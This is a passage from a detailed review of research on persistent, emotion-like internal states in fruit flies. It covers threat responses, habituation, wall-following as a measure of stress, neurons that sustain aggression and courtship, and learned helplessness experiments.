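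But these neurons do not seem to control the fly's whole response to threat. Flies that could not make tachykinin did not avoid the square but still walked more after the puffs. Activating the cluster made flies avoid the square without making them walk significantly more. In Anderson and Adolphs's comparison with the body clock, the cluster looks more like the machinery for one daily rhythm than the clock that controls them all.

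A central threat state could still control both avoidance and walking, with the cluster carrying out only part of its effects. The antenna experiment casts some doubt on this. Without the wind-sensing segment, the peak calcium response in the cluster fell by about 60% and the avoidance disappeared, but the flies still tended to walk more. The two responses may therefore depend on different sensory signals. Alternatively, a weaker central state might be enough to make a fly walk more but not to make it avoid the square.

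The change in vision was also selective, as the puffs did not alter flies' normal tendency to walk towards a tall vertical bar. After puffs, the square caused rhythmic activity in the tachykinin neurons at roughly four to eight cycles per second, but the bar did not. When the researchers used light to impose a rhythm of six cycles per second on these neurons, flies avoided the square without puffs and became less attracted to the bar. The neurons can therefore make several kinds of object less attractive, but a real threat does not have this effect on everything a fly sees.

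Ten seconds is also much shorter than hungry flies take to return to their food after repeated shadows. If the tachykinin neurons' activity fades as quickly after a shadow as after a puff, something else must keep flies off the food. The fly brain does have slower mechanisms, including the ones that keep males courting or fighting for minutes.

### When repetition weakens the response

Repeated threats do not always produce more agitation. In *A simple high-throughput method for automated detection of Drosophila melanogaster light-dependent behaviours* (2022), Moulin, Dey and colleagues kept single flies in glass tubes and recorded their movements with infrared beams. When they turned off the lights for one second every half hour, the flies moved more for up to 30 seconds afterwards but did not jump. The researchers then repeated the dark periods more often, for two hours, in two strains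 of fly.

| Time between dark periods | Red-eyed wild-type flies | White-eyed mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | No decline in response | Response declined |
| 1 minute | Response declined | Response weak from the start, with no further decline |

This looks like habituation, in which an animal responds less to a repeated stimulus, and not just because it is tired. But Moulin and colleagues urge caution because the flies varied widely. In the half-hourly test, the red-eyed flies did not respond to 59% of the dark periods, and the white-eyed flies did not respond to 31%. Some flies moved less after the darkness than before it.

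Part of the decline could come from how the researchers measured the response. They took each fly's average movement in the 30 seconds after a dark period and subtracted its average in the 30 seconds before. With dark periods a minute apart, agitation left over from one could raise the "before" figure for the next. If movement were proportional to *S* in the illustrative model, this would reduce the measured response by about 18%, even in flies that were not habituating. But the full reduction would occur within the first few minutes, so it cannot explain a decline that continues over two hours. Nor can it explain the decline in white-eyed flies at five-minute intervals.

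The simple leaky integrator cannot explain those declines either. If *τ* is 20 seconds, only 5% of *S* is left after a minute, so *S* would hardly build up, but each dark period would still add as much as the last. Some other process must make the later dark periods add less to *S*.

Both processes could operate in the same fly. Suppose each shadow adds 3% less to *S* than the previous one, with no recovery in between. In the illustrative example with shadows three seconds apart, the fly still stays away for 45 seconds after ten shadows, compared with 39 seconds after five. With shadows a minute apart, almost nothing accumulates, and by the thirtieth shadow *S* no longer reaches the threshold. Whether the same fly looked increasingly frightened or increasingly indifferent would therefore depend on the number and spacing of the shadows.

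Longer bursts could test this idea. In the example, *S* peaks at the thirteenth shadow and then falls, so the return time should lengthen and then shorten with more shadows. With a simple leaky integrator, the return time would level off instead.

The number of repetitions may matter as much as the spacing. In two hours, flies in the one-minute test experienced about 120 dark periods, compared with 24 in the five-minute test. Short intervals also do not always favour build-up, since the most closely spaced pulses in Boivin and colleagues' study made larvae less responsive.

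The kind of stimulus probably matters too. A moving shadow has an edge that crosses the fly's field of view, as a predator might, while turning off the lights darkens everything at once. It would make sense for flies to get used to general darkness more quickly, because clouds and leaves often block the sun harmlessly.

Neuroscience News' *Why Some Individuals Adapt to Fear Faster Than Others* describes mice that repeatedly saw a looming shape. Some kept escaping and became highly aroused, while others quickly got used to it. The two patterns depended on different brain pathways. If flies vary in the same way, a group's average response will depend on the proportion of each kind.

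Flies could habituate and still have an emotion state. According to Caltech's account, ten gunshots would frighten a person more than one, but people at a shooting range get used to the noise. Scalability therefore doesn't require every repetition to increase the response. Repetition increases it only if the animal still treats the stimulus as a threat, and a fly that has survived a hundred dark periods unharmed may no longer do so.

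Researchers could test what makes the response build up or habituate by showing single flies of one strain either moving shadows or brief darkness, at intervals of three seconds, one minute and five minutes. They should measure how long each fly takes to return to food, and compare the flies after equal numbers of repetitions. Once the response has faded, a puff of air would show whether the flies are tired, because flies that have habituated to the shadow should still react strongly to the puff.

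## Wall-following in an open arena as a sign of good or bad states

The shadow and air-puff experiments measure how flies react to a particular threat. A more general test would show whether a fly is in a good or a bad state, whatever the cause. Psychologists have used such a test on rodents since the 1930s, and in 2016 a laboratory in Singapore reported that it also works on flies.

### The open field test

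In the open field test, which Hall introduced in 1934, a researcher puts an animal in an unfamiliar walled arena and records where it goes. *Approach–Avoidance Conflict Paradigms in Animal and Human Studies of Anxiety* (2025) describes the test as a conflict between exploring and avoiding predators. Rats and mice usually keep to the walls, and anxious ones spend even less time in the centre. Benzodiazepines, tranquillisers such as diazepam (Valium), make them spend more time there.

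Flies also tend to stay near the edge, which is called wall-following. In *Modeling Drosophila Positional Preferences in Open Field Arenas*, Soibam, Goldfeder and colleagues (2012) found that flies in a round arena 8.4 cm across spent 88% of their time within 6 mm of the wall, a strip that makes up only about 27% of the floor.

Even mice may stay near a wall for reasons other than anxiety. In *Neurobehavioral Consequences of the 5′-AMP-Induced Torpor-like Hypothermic State* (2026), mice recovering from a drug-induced state like hibernation entered the centre of an open field less often than usual. The researchers think the mice were probably anxious, but warn that the open field test alone cannot establish this because keeping to the edge also saves energy.

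### The first comparison with rodents

In *Ancient Anxiety Pathways Influence Drosophila Defense Behaviors*, Mohammad, Aryal and colleagues (2016) tested whether treatments that change anxiety in rodents change wall-following in flies in the same direction. They tracked flies for ten minutes in small glass-topped chambers. To compare the species, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

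Diazepam reduced wall-following in flies by 0.83 on this scale, and it reduced anxiety-related behaviour by an average of 0.85 in 382 published rodent experiments. Heat, physical restraint and ten days of isolation increased wall-following in flies, and they also increase anxiety in rodents. Mohammad and colleagues also altered the serotonin transporter, a protein that takes serotonin back into neurons after its release. Flies with less of it followed the walls more (*g* = 0.63 and 0.48 with two versions of RNA interference) and flies with extra transporter followed them less (*g* = −0.53), the same pattern as in mice.

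Across nine treatments, the effects on flies and rodents were strongly correlated, with an adjusted R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect fit. The high R² is less impressive because some of the treatments raise anxiety and others lower it, so the points fall into two clusters. A line through two clusters can fit well even if the sizes of the effects within each cluster are unrelated.

The choice of treatments probably helped as well. Flies have two genes that resemble the mouse gene for one serotonin receptor. Altering the first clearly changed wall-following, but altering the second had little effect. The nine treatments that Mohammad and colleagues tested in a second experiment included altering the first gene but not the second.

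That second experiment gave flies a choice between light and dark, because anxious rodents prefer the dark. All nine treatments shifted the flies' choice in the direction expected from rodents, six of them significantly. This is useful support because a fly can choose the dark without following a wall.

The researchers also reduced the activity of 17 fly genes whose mouse counterparts were candidates for a role in anxiety. Four of these changes reduced wall-following, while none of 17 randomly chosen genes had an effect. If four of the 34 genes were picked at random, all four would be candidates about 5% of the time. Two of the four genes that affected wall-following encode receptors thought to respond to drosulfakinin, the neuropeptide that inhibits rolling in larvae.

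### Seven kinds of stress

In November 2026, Yi Lueningschroer-Wang and four colleagues at the University of Würzburg published a broader set of tests in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*. They put single male flies in round arenas 1 cm across and 2 mm high, and filmed them for ten minutes at five frames a second. In each of the roughly 3,000 frames, they calculated the fly's distance from the centre:

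*d* = √((*x* − *x*₀)² + (*y* − *y*₀)²)

Here (*x*, *y*) is the fly's position and (*x*₀, *y*₀) is the centre of the arena. The wall-following score is the median of *d*. Total walking is the sum of the distances between successive positions.

Mohammad and colleagues measured walking speed mainly to check that it did not explain wall-following. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues treated total walking as a second result, taking it as a sign of arousal (how activated the animal is) and wall-following as a sign of valence.

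The researchers first combined several stressors, isolating each fly for a day without food on a shaker that kept it awake. Both measures rose, then returned to their earlier levels after a day with food, other males and virgin females. Neither measure changed in flies tested on three consecutive days without stress. The researchers then applied each stressor separately.

| Treatment | Wall-following | Total walking | After relief |
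|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation for 2 and 4 days | Rose | Rose | Both fell, but wall-following stayed above baseline |
| Starvation for 1 and 2 days | Rose | Rose after 2 days | Both fell, but wall-following stayed above baseline |
| No sleep by day and into the evening | Rose | Unclear | Wall-following fell, but total walking was above baseline |
| Rejection by mated females, one hour a day for 2 days | Rose | Rose | After mating, wall-following fell partway and total walking rose further |
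| Five sharp taps of the arena on a table | Rose | Rose, in one test only after a second round | Both were back to baseline when tested 30 minutes later |
| 37°C during the test | Rose | Rose | Not tested |
| Ten electric foot shocks | Rose | Rose | Both were back to baseline the next day |

The reaction to tapping outlasted the taps but was back to baseline by the next measurement, half an hour later, and was still there after an hour. This counts as persistence, but the researchers did not track the decay closely enough to compare it with a leaky integrator. Longer isolation and starvation had larger effects, which is some evidence of scalability.

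A second set of foot shocks the next day increased wall-following again but not total walking. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues compare this with learned helplessness, in which animals become less active after shocks they cannot control.

Some of the treatments' effects have simpler explanations. The arena was on a hot plate during the heat test, so a fly may have gone to the wall to get off the floor. The rejected males may have changed partly because they were maturing. According to the methods section, they were about two days old at their first test, and the team found elsewhere that wall-following increases between the ages of two or three days and five or six days. However, the results section gives the males' age as seven days in all these tests. Maturing also would not explain why wall-following fell after mating.

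The researchers also excluded flies that did not move, although a frightened fly may freeze. They left out flies that never walked along the wall too, because their software used each fly's path to find the centre of the arena. This would remove some of the flies with the least wall-following.

### Reward neurons, serotonin and drugs

The strongest evidence that wall-following reflects good or bad states comes from the PAM neurons, dopamine neurons that signal reward. Activating them can make flies remember an odour as attractive or move towards a light. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues found that silencing these neurons made flies follow the wall more but not walk more, while activating them made flies follow the wall less and walk less.

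The activated flies had spent a night at 29°C, which opened the channels that made their PAM neurons fire. They then spent three hours at 25°C before being tested at 20°C. The channels were therefore probably no longer driving the neurons during the test, and the change in behaviour had outlasted the stimulation by hours. The effect of tapping the arena, by contrast, was gone in half an hour.

The team ran similar tests on neurons that make neuropeptide F, a relative of neuropeptide Y, which reduces fear and anxiety in mammals. Activating these neurons reduced wall-following without changing total walking. Silencing them changed neither, so flies do not seem to need these neurons' activity to keep wall-following at its normal level. Mutants with impaired neuropeptide production followed the wall less than controls. Since neuropeptide F seems to reduce wall-following, other neuropeptides presumably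 increase it.

The serotonin results partly conflict with those of the earlier study. Extra serotonin transporter reduced wall-following, as Mohammad and colleagues had found in Singapore. But reducing the transporter also reduced wall-following, whereas they had found an increase. Both laboratories used the same RNA interference line, GD3824, and the same kind of genetic driver, so a difference in genetic tools does not easily explain the conflict.

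Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues suggest that too much and too little serotonin could have similar effects, perhaps because flies have five types of serotonin receptor. Dopamine sometimes works this way. For example, both high and low levels increase courtship between male flies. But this would not explain why two laboratories got opposite results from the same change. The Singapore team used square chambers and warmed the flies to 31°C rather than 29°C, and either difference might matter.

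Ethanol did not calm the flies. Those that drank a 10% solution followed the wall slightly more and walked slightly less than controls. The Singapore team had given its flies diazepam dissolved in ethanol, so the diazepam rather than the ethanol probably reduced their wall-following.

The Würzburg team also gave flies diazepam without ethanol, but their paper is inconsistent about the result. According to the results and discussion sections, diazepam reduced wall-following, but according to the figure legend, it increased wall-following. An upside-down axis is an unlikely explanation, because the legend and the text match on ethanol in the same figure. The reduction is probably the real result, since it appears twice and the researchers base an argument on it, but readers would have to check the raw data to be sure.

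The paper has other contradictions of this kind. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues report in the results that reducing the serotonin transporter lowered wall-following, but in the discussion they write that wall-following rose. The text and legends also differ on the direction of age's effect, on whether sleep loss changed total walking, and on whether wall-following rose or fell when males that had been kept from females mated again. These contradictions make the paper harder to use as evidence for the direction of an effect, though they don't mean that the experiments were bad.

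Even a clear diazepam result would give the test only limited support. In a reply to the paper's reviewers, the Würzburg team notes that diazepam had a significant effect in only 59% of the rodent open field tests covered by a 2022 review. If the drug often fails to change rodents' behaviour, it is a rather unreliable way to check whether the same behaviour means anxiety in flies.

### Other reasons to follow a wall

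Soibam and colleagues showed that a simulated fly can follow walls without any fear of the centre. Away from walls, the program draws the length and angle of each step at random from steps that real flies took in the middle of an arena. Most of these steps go roughly straight ahead, so the simulated fly soon reaches a wall. Any wall in front of the fly attracts it, but the attraction weakens steadily with distance, to zero at about 6 mm.

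This simulated fly used a square arena much as real flies did, including their apparent preference for corners. It matched them in three other arenas, but in one shaped like Texas it spent less time than real flies in one of the sharp corners. The researchers suggest that real flies may treat such places as shelter. They also tested four mutant strains, one of them completely blind, and these flies still spent 72–79% of their time within 6 mm of the wall. Flies therefore don't need to see an exposed centre to follow walls.

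The simulation explains why an untreated fly stays near a wall, but not why foot shocks or silencing its reward neurons would make it stay closer. Stress could make flies walk straighter or make walls more attractive to them. Researchers could find out which by fitting the model separately to stressed and unstressed flies. Stronger attraction to walls would be better evidence of a defensive state than straighter walking, but it would not prove one.

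The small arena makes the question harder to answer. No point in a 1 cm arena is more than 5 mm from the wall, so a simulated fly would be within range of a wall almost everywhere. *DVT*, which describes software for tracking flies, counts the outer 3 mm of a 37 mm chamber as its edge. In a 1 cm arena, the same strip would cover 84% of the floor. Half the floor is more than 3.5 mm from the centre, so even a fly that wandered at random would have a fairly high wall-following score, and only changes in the score are informative.

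A fly in such a small space may also be looking for a way out, as Xiao and Robertson (2015) suggest in *Locomotion Induced by Spatial Restriction in Adult Drosophila*. They found that males of a common laboratory strain walked about 11 cm a minute in arenas 3.8 cm wide but more than 30 cm a minute in arenas 1.3 cm wide, where the flies circled the edge almost without stopping for an hour.

Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues used the same strain but found that untreated males walked about equally far in arenas 1, 2.2 and 5.8 cm wide. They argue that their flies were not simply exploring, because exploration should decline as an arena becomes familiar, and the flies' walking stayed level for an hour. *opynfield*, which presents software for analysing open field tests, also describes exploration as declining with familiarity. The steady walking is good evidence against curiosity about a new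 place, but weaker evidence against a search for an exit, since a fly that has not found one may keep looking. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues think the walking may include attempts to escape.

Threat and exploration are also hard to separate because threat can cause exploration. De la Flor and colleagues found that flies explored more after seeing a jumping spider, and flies explore an arena largely by walking along its boundary. A threatened fly could therefore follow the wall more to gather information rather than to avoid the centre.

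Hungry flies also walk to find food. Hormonal changes make starved flies hyperactive, and Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the increase in total walking. Searching can also affect where an animal goes. In *Finding a path* (2025), untreated fly larvae left the centre of an empty dish within 30 seconds and stayed at the edge. Larvae that had touched an object possibly associated with food instead searched nearby after the researchers removed it.

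One reviewer objected that total walking can reflect hunger, exhaustion, sex drive or sedation rather than emotion. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues replied that they could not settle this, and asked what evidence there was that a fly's hunger-driven activity did not come with an emotion-like state. But the burden of proof is on researchers who use total walking to measure arousal, and they need evidence that it reflects more than how much a fly walks.

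However, general activity explains wall-following poorly. Among 2,046 flies in the Singapore study, walking speed accounted for only 18% of the variation in wall-following. In Würzburg, silencing PAM neurons and activating neuropeptide F neurons changed wall-following but not total walking. Foot shocks made flies with extra serotonin transporter walk more without significantly increasing their wall-following. Wall-following and general activity must therefore depend on at least partly different processes.

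A dark shelter in the middle of the arena could help distinguish defence from most other explanations for wall-following. If stressed flies stay close to the wall for protection, they should move to the shelter. Flies that are looking for an exit or exploring the boundary should keep circling the edge.

### Good states and human labels

The evidence that wall-following reflects negative states is much better than the evidence that it reflects positive ones. In the stress experiments, the "positive" conditions mostly relieved something bad, such as by providing food after starvation. They brought wall-following back towards its starting level but not clearly below it. Among males that had not been stressed, mated and unmated flies followed the wall equally, even though mating acts as a reward for males and so should be a good test of a positive state.

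Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues point out that their control flies already had food, company and comfortable conditions, which may have left little room for improvement. This is reasonable for most of the experiments, but it does not explain the result for males that had no mates. Activating reward neurons did reduce wall-following in unstressed flies, so the score can fall below its usual level, but no ordinary reward has been shown to have the same effect.

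The researchers also plotted their results on a chart based on the circumplex model, which arranges human emotions by valence and arousal. Most of the stressors fell in the quarter that contains "fearful" and "stressed" in humans. Ethanol and repeated foot shocks fell with "depressed" and "bored", while mating after rejection fell with "joy".

These labels add very little, because any treatment that changes both measures falls in one of the four quarters, whatever the measures mean. The flies in the "joy" quarter were placed there by comparison with their own behaviour after rejection, and they still followed the wall more than they had before the females rejected them.

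The chart is also weak evidence of generalization. Seven kinds of stress increased wall-following, but the experiment recorded only where flies went and how far they walked. The stresses could all lead to one negative state, or to very different states that look the same on these measures. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the similar reactions may largely be due to the test itself.

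## Neurons that keep a fly aggressive or courting

Foot shocks, hunger and isolation all make flies keep closer to the wall, but experiments that start with a stressor can't show which cells maintain the resulting state, or whether all three stressors produce the same state. Researchers studying courtship and fighting often start with the cells instead, switching on a few known neurons for a minute or less and then observing the fly for several minutes.

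### Fighting ten minutes after the light

P1 neurons, which only male flies have, respond to female pheromones and can promote both courtship and fighting. Biologists thought they controlled only courtship until Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues (2015) searched for neurons that make males fight, in *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*. They put a heat-activated channel in a different set of neurons in each of 3,038 Gal4 lines, then warmed the males in pairs. Males from 19 lines fought more, and males from three of those lines also sang more. The only neurons these three lines clearly shared were a group of P1 neurons, about 8–10 on each side of the brain.

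The team then activated the P1 neurons with light, which is easier to turn on and off than heat. At 20 flashes a second or fewer, pairs of males fought more but hardly sang. At 30 or more, they sang while the light was on and fought once it went off. After one minute of light, the fighting continued for at least ten minutes.

Two fighting flies can keep provoking each other, so continued fighting alone does not show a lasting state inside either of them. Hoopfer and colleagues therefore paired males whose P1 neurons had been activated with peaceful males that had normal P1 neurons. The activated males still attacked for at least ten minutes. In a stricter test, the researchers put an opaque barrier between two males, turned on the light for one minute, and removed the barrier either one or ten minutes later. In the ten-minute test, the males had stopped singing and had been walking normally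 for at least five minutes before they met. They still fought more than males that had received no light, but their fighting took longer to peak than in males that met after one minute, which suggests the state was fading.

This is stronger evidence of an internal state than the flies' slow return to food after a shadow, which may partly be time spent searching. The males behind the barrier had no unfinished action to complete, and their aggression appeared only when they met another male. The aggression also depended on the other male, since activated males lunged less at those without the cells that make a fly's surface pheromones.

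The experiment does not show that flies need P1 neurons to fight. Hoopfer and colleagues silenced or killed P1 neurons, but this did not reduce ordinary fighting. They may have missed some of the cells, or other neurons may also be able to trigger fighting.

### The search for neurons that stay active

P1 neurons do not keep a fly aggressive or courting by continuing to fire. In restrained flies, their calcium signal falls to about 37% of its peak in 15 seconds, so only about 2% is left after a minute. In *Neurons That Function Within an Integrator to Promote a Persistent Behavioral State*, Jung, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) looked for cells that respond to P1 neurons and stay active longer.

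Researchers made the P1 neurons sensitive to light and put a calcium indicator in about 2,000 neurons that use *fruitless*, a gene involved in male courtship and aggression. In a typical fly, they could record from 191 of these neurons, and about 37 responded when light activated the P1 neurons. Some responses faded as fast as those of the P1 neurons, but a few groups of neurons stayed active more than five times as long.

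Two of these groups appeared reliably and contained enough cells to study, but the researchers had a suitable Gal4 driver for only one. To identify the cells in that group, they used a laser to make the cells' branches glow and compared their shape with images of known neurons. The cells were pCd neurons, which biologists already knew from research on whether females accept a mate. The neurons' signal takes about 83 seconds to fall to 37% of its peak. P1 neurons do not seem to connect to them directly, so other cells must pass the signal on.

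When Jung and colleagues silenced the pCd neurons, males sang as usual while light activated their P1 neurons, but much less after the light went off. Pairs of males also fought much less after the light went off. The immediate and lasting responses to P1 activation therefore depend on partly separate pathways.

Activating pCd neurons with light had no visible effect on a male that was alone. But if a dead female was in the chamber, he courted her far more than usual and continued for several minutes after the light went off. Pairs of males also fought more after pCd activation, but only with a dead female present. The neurons seem to strengthen and prolong a response that something else has to start.

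pCd neurons also sustain courtship and aggression without artificial activation. Males with silenced pCd neurons began to court and fight normally, but their singing dwindled over 15 minutes and their fights did not escalate. Jung and colleagues could fit both results with a leaky integrator, the kind of model Gibson and colleagues had used for the shadow response without knowing what quantity was being stored. In Jung and colleagues' model, silencing the neurons changed only how fast the stored quantity leaked away.

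A female can also produce the lasting state, so it is not just a side effect of shining light on flies with altered neurons. After five minutes with a live female, males lunged more at another male in an arena without her. Briefly silencing the pCd neurons during this test removed the effect, but doing the same to the P1 neurons did not.

Hoopfer and colleagues suggest that the state acts as a memory of a potential mate, which gives the male a reason to fight a rival he meets later. Yonil Jung's doctoral thesis, *Neurons That Control Social States in Drosophila melanogaster* (2020), describes how this could work. About half of the pCd cells that respond to P1 neurons also respond to a male pheromone that promotes fighting. When the pheromone arrived 30 seconds after P1 activation, 90% of them responded, and the typical response was 1.8 times as large.

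### How a short signal becomes a long one

The pCd neurons could stay active because they belong to a loop of cells that excite one another, or because a slow-acting chemical keeps exciting them. In a loop, each cell's firing partly replaces the activity that the others lose. Suppose the activity would fade with a time constant *τ*₀ without feedback, and the feedback makes up for a fraction *w* of the loss. The activity then fades with a longer time constant:

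*τ* = *τ*₀ / (1 − *w*)

When Jung and colleagues activated the pCd neurons directly, the signal faded with a time constant of 13.4 seconds, compared with 83 seconds when they activated the P1 neurons. If the whole difference came from feedback, the feedback strength *w* would be about 0.84. Raising *w* to 0.9 would lengthen the time constant to 134 seconds, and lowering it to 0.7 would shorten it to 45 seconds. A modest change in feedback strength could therefore greatly change how long a fly stayed aroused.

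The equation simplifies the loop. If the loop were this simple, activating the pCd neurons directly should also have started the feedback. The other cells in the loop may need their own input from the P1 neurons before they contribute.

A slow chemical such as a neuropeptide would work differently, because it can leave other neurons easier to excite even when they are not firing.

Briefly silencing neurons can help show what keeps them active. If a loop sustains the activity, the interruption should end it, but if a lingering chemical or another group of cells is driving the neurons, they should start again as soon as the silencing stops. Jung and colleagues activated the P1 neurons for five seconds, waited 25 seconds, and then silenced the pCd neurons for about ten. The pCd signal dropped by about 68% and stayed low afterwards. Activating the P1 neurons again brought back the long response,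 so the silencing had not damaged the cells. When the researchers did the same to a neighbouring group of cells with long-lasting activity, the activity quickly recovered. The pCd neurons therefore seem to help sustain the activity, while the neighbouring group seems only to receive it from elsewhere.

Jung's thesis gives preliminary evidence about other possible parts of the loop. The second reliable group of long-lasting cells appears to connect with the pCd neurons in both directions. Activating either group alone produced a short response, but activating them together produced a long response in both. However, the driver for the second group also labels many unrelated cells. Serotonin may also be involved, because males with less of one serotonin receptor in their *fruitless* neurons fought less after P1 activation.

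None of this fully explains the barrier experiment. With a time constant of 83 seconds, less than a thousandth of the pCd signal would remain after ten minutes, yet the males still fought more than usual. Jung points out this mismatch and suggests there may be a second, slower mechanism. After repeated P1 activation, the pCd neurons respond more strongly to the next activation, even once their own activity has returned to normal. Part of the state might therefore be a change in sensitivity rather than continued firing. The heat hypersensitivity of injured flies is also a change in sensitivity, although it results from the death of neurons. The pCd signal may also last longer in a freely moving fly than in one with its head fixed under a microscope.

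### Three types of neuron in aggressive females

Female flies fight by shoving and head-butting each other. In *The neural basis for a persistent internal state in Drosophila females* (Deutsch, Pacheco and colleagues, 2020), activating two types of brain neuron, pC1d and pC1e, together for several minutes made females aggressive for some time afterwards. The genetic driver labelled both types, so the researchers could not tell which one mattered. A wiring map then showed that both types send connections to and receive them from a third type, aIPg, which also causes aggression. A loop between the three seemed a good explanation for the lasting state.

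Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025), in *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*, compared the cell types under the same conditions. They separated two females with a sliding metal door, activated the chosen neurons in both with about 30 seconds of flashing red light, and opened the door ten minutes later.

| Neurons activated | Aggression while the light is on | Aggression ten minutes later |
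|---|---|---|
| aIPg | Yes | Yes |
| pC1d | Yes | No |
| pC1e | No | Not tested with the door |
| pC1d and pC1e together | Yes | Yes |

In females that could interact freely, activating pC1e alone did not cause aggression after the light went off either. In preliminary tests with the door, aggression persisted after one, five and ten minutes but not after 30, so the state seems to fade between ten and 30 minutes.

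The pC1d result shows that making a fly fight is not enough to leave it in an aggressive state. Rather like the males' pCd neurons, the pC1e neurons do not cause fighting but can help prolong it, though nobody knows how.

The experiments did not support the proposed loop. The aIPg and pC1d neurons excite each other, so if this mutual excitation maintained the aggressive state, silencing pC1d should have shortened the aggression that followed aIPg activation, but it made no significant difference. Chiu and colleagues also recorded from both cell types in restrained flies and found that neither stayed active, even after five minutes of stimulation. After the 30-second stimulation, the aIPg signal faded with a time constant of about five seconds. The state must be stored elsewhere, perhaps in neurons that receive signals from aIPg. A neuropeptide could also be responsible, and aIPg neurons make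 one.

The females could interact throughout the silencing experiment, so they might have kept each other aggressive even if silencing pC1d had weakened the state inside each fly. Repeating the experiment with the door would solve this problem. The recordings do not have it and are the better evidence against the loop.

The aggression lasts longer when flies are more crowded. In an earlier study, it continued for only tens of seconds after aIPg activation, while Chiu and colleagues saw it last for minutes in females that could interact freely but were much more crowded. It also lasted longer when they put 40 females instead of 15 in the same large arena. Experiments that time how long a group of flies stays agitated, including those that use shadows, may therefore partly measure how often the flies bump into one another.

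### A mouse after the rat has gone

In mice, some neurons stay active after a real threat is gone. *Stimulus-specific hypothalamic encoding of a persistent defensive state* (Kennedy, Kunwar and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus. According to Neuroscience News' *How Fear Persists in the Mouse Brain*, these neurons stayed active for tens of seconds after the researchers removed a rat. During this time the mice kept close to the walls of the arena, and silencing the neurons reduced this behaviour.

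Sounds at the frequency of rat calls had the same effect, so the neurons were not just responding to a lingering smell. The rat and the sounds activated different but overlapping sets of cells. The researchers built computer models of the circuit to find out how it could stay active while keeping a record of which threat had set it off. The models could do both only when they combined a feedback loop with slow chemicals; neither was enough alone.

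*Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* (2015) found that activating these mouse neurons is enough to cause several kinds of defensive behaviour, so the same population can start the response as well as stay active afterwards. In flies, different neurons seem to do these two jobs, because P1 and aIPg neurons start the behaviour but soon stop firing. The mouse state is also closer to fear than fly aggression is, since a predator triggers it. The nearest equivalent in flies is the cluster of tachykinin neurons that makes them avoid a black square after air puffs, but it stays active for only about ten seconds.

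### One state or several, and whether it is pleasant

The fly experiments show that a lasting internal state can cause behaviour, and they identify some of the cells that start or sustain it. They come closer than the air-puff experiments to passing the body-clock test, in which changing a central state should change several behaviours together. Silencing the pCd neurons shortened both singing and fighting, whereas the tachykinin neurons seem to control avoidance but not the extra walking.

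Besides courtship and fighting, P1 neurons affect sleep. In *Hierarchical Control of Drosophila Sleep, Courtship, and Feeding Behaviors*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018) found that mild activation of these neurons changed how males slept without affecting courtship or feeding. This could mean that one state has different effects as it grows stronger, or that P1 neurons send signals to several circuits, each with its own threshold. Hoopfer and colleagues leave open whether there is one general state of social arousal or separate states for courtship and aggression. The pCd results support a shared state, at least for the first minute or two.

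The barrier and door experiments do not show whether the state is positive or negative for the fly. Fighting is a poor guide, because an animal might attack to end something unpleasant or to get something it wants. There is some evidence that activating P1 neurons has positive valence by the behavioural definition. In *Neural circuit mechanisms linking courtship and reward in Drosophila males*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that courtship is rewarding for males and that activating P1 neurons can mimic this effect.

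That result applies to the activation itself, and the state that remains ten minutes later could be different. A male might find courtship rewarding but the wait afterwards frustrating, or the later state might be neither positive nor negative and only make him quicker to react to other flies. To test this, researchers could activate the P1 neurons of a solitary male, wait until he had stopped singing, and then expose him to an odour. If he later approached that odour more than males that had smelled it without activation, the lingering state would probably be positive. If he avoided it more than they did, the state would probably be negative. The same test would work for aIPg neurons in females, whose lingering aggressive state could also be positive or negative.

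## Helplessness, reduced motivation and pessimistic choices

P1 neurons promote attacks, even when a male meets his rival ten minutes after the neurons were active. The evidence that emotion-like states generalize would be more convincing if a bad experience changed behaviour that had little to do with that experience. Researchers have looked for such changes in flies after heat or shocks that the flies could not stop, days of vibration, and one minute of shaking.

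### Heat that only one fly can stop

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end the shocks by pressing a lever, but the other had no control over them. When the dogs could later escape shocks by jumping over a low partition, those that had lacked control were slower to leave. Psychologists call this learned helplessness and use it as an animal model of depression.

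*Flies cope with uncontrollable stress by learned helplessness* (2013) applied the same design to flies. Each fly walks in its own small dark chamber. If the "master" fly stops for about a second, its chamber heats up, then cools as soon as the fly walks again. The chamber of a second, "yoked" fly heats and cools at the same moments, whatever that fly is doing. Both flies receive the same number of heat pulses, of the same strength and length, so the amount of heat cannot explain any later difference in their behavior.

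Yang (2015), in *A systematic study of learned helplessness in Drosophila melanogaster*, reports results for 180 pairs of master and yoked flies. During ten minutes of pulses at 37°C, yoked flies that were sitting when the heat came on took longer than masters to start walking. Yoked flies that were already walking turned round, as if to leave a hot spot, in 24% of pulses at first but in only about 7% during the last four minutes. In a 30-second test without heat, the yoked flies were 46% less active than the masters, and their pauses averaged 8.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 for the masters.

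Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, repeated the experiment with 20 minutes of electric shocks and 220 pairs. For ten minutes after the shocks, yoked flies walked less and more slowly than masters and made fewer but longer pauses. The masters behaved like unshocked flies, so the difference cannot be explained by the shocks training the masters to keep walking. Flies sense heat and shock through different receptors and pathways, which makes it more likely that lack of control was the common cause.

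The yoked flies were not simply exhausted, since both they and the masters were active more than 80% of the time when Yang held the chambers at 37°C during the test. The yoked flies therefore did not sit passively in constant heat, which limits the comparison with Seligman and Maier's dogs. When Batsching and colleagues gave yoked flies control over the shocks, the flies gradually came to behave like masters, although this took more than ten minutes.

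### Lack of control or punished walking

In the yoked design, both flies receive the same shocks, but the master receives them only while resting, whereas the yoked fly also receives them while walking. The yoked fly might therefore learn that walking brings shocks, which would be learned inactivity rather than helplessness. Batsching and colleagues think it very unlikely that shocks during walking caused the changes, but they accept that their experiment cannot exclude it.

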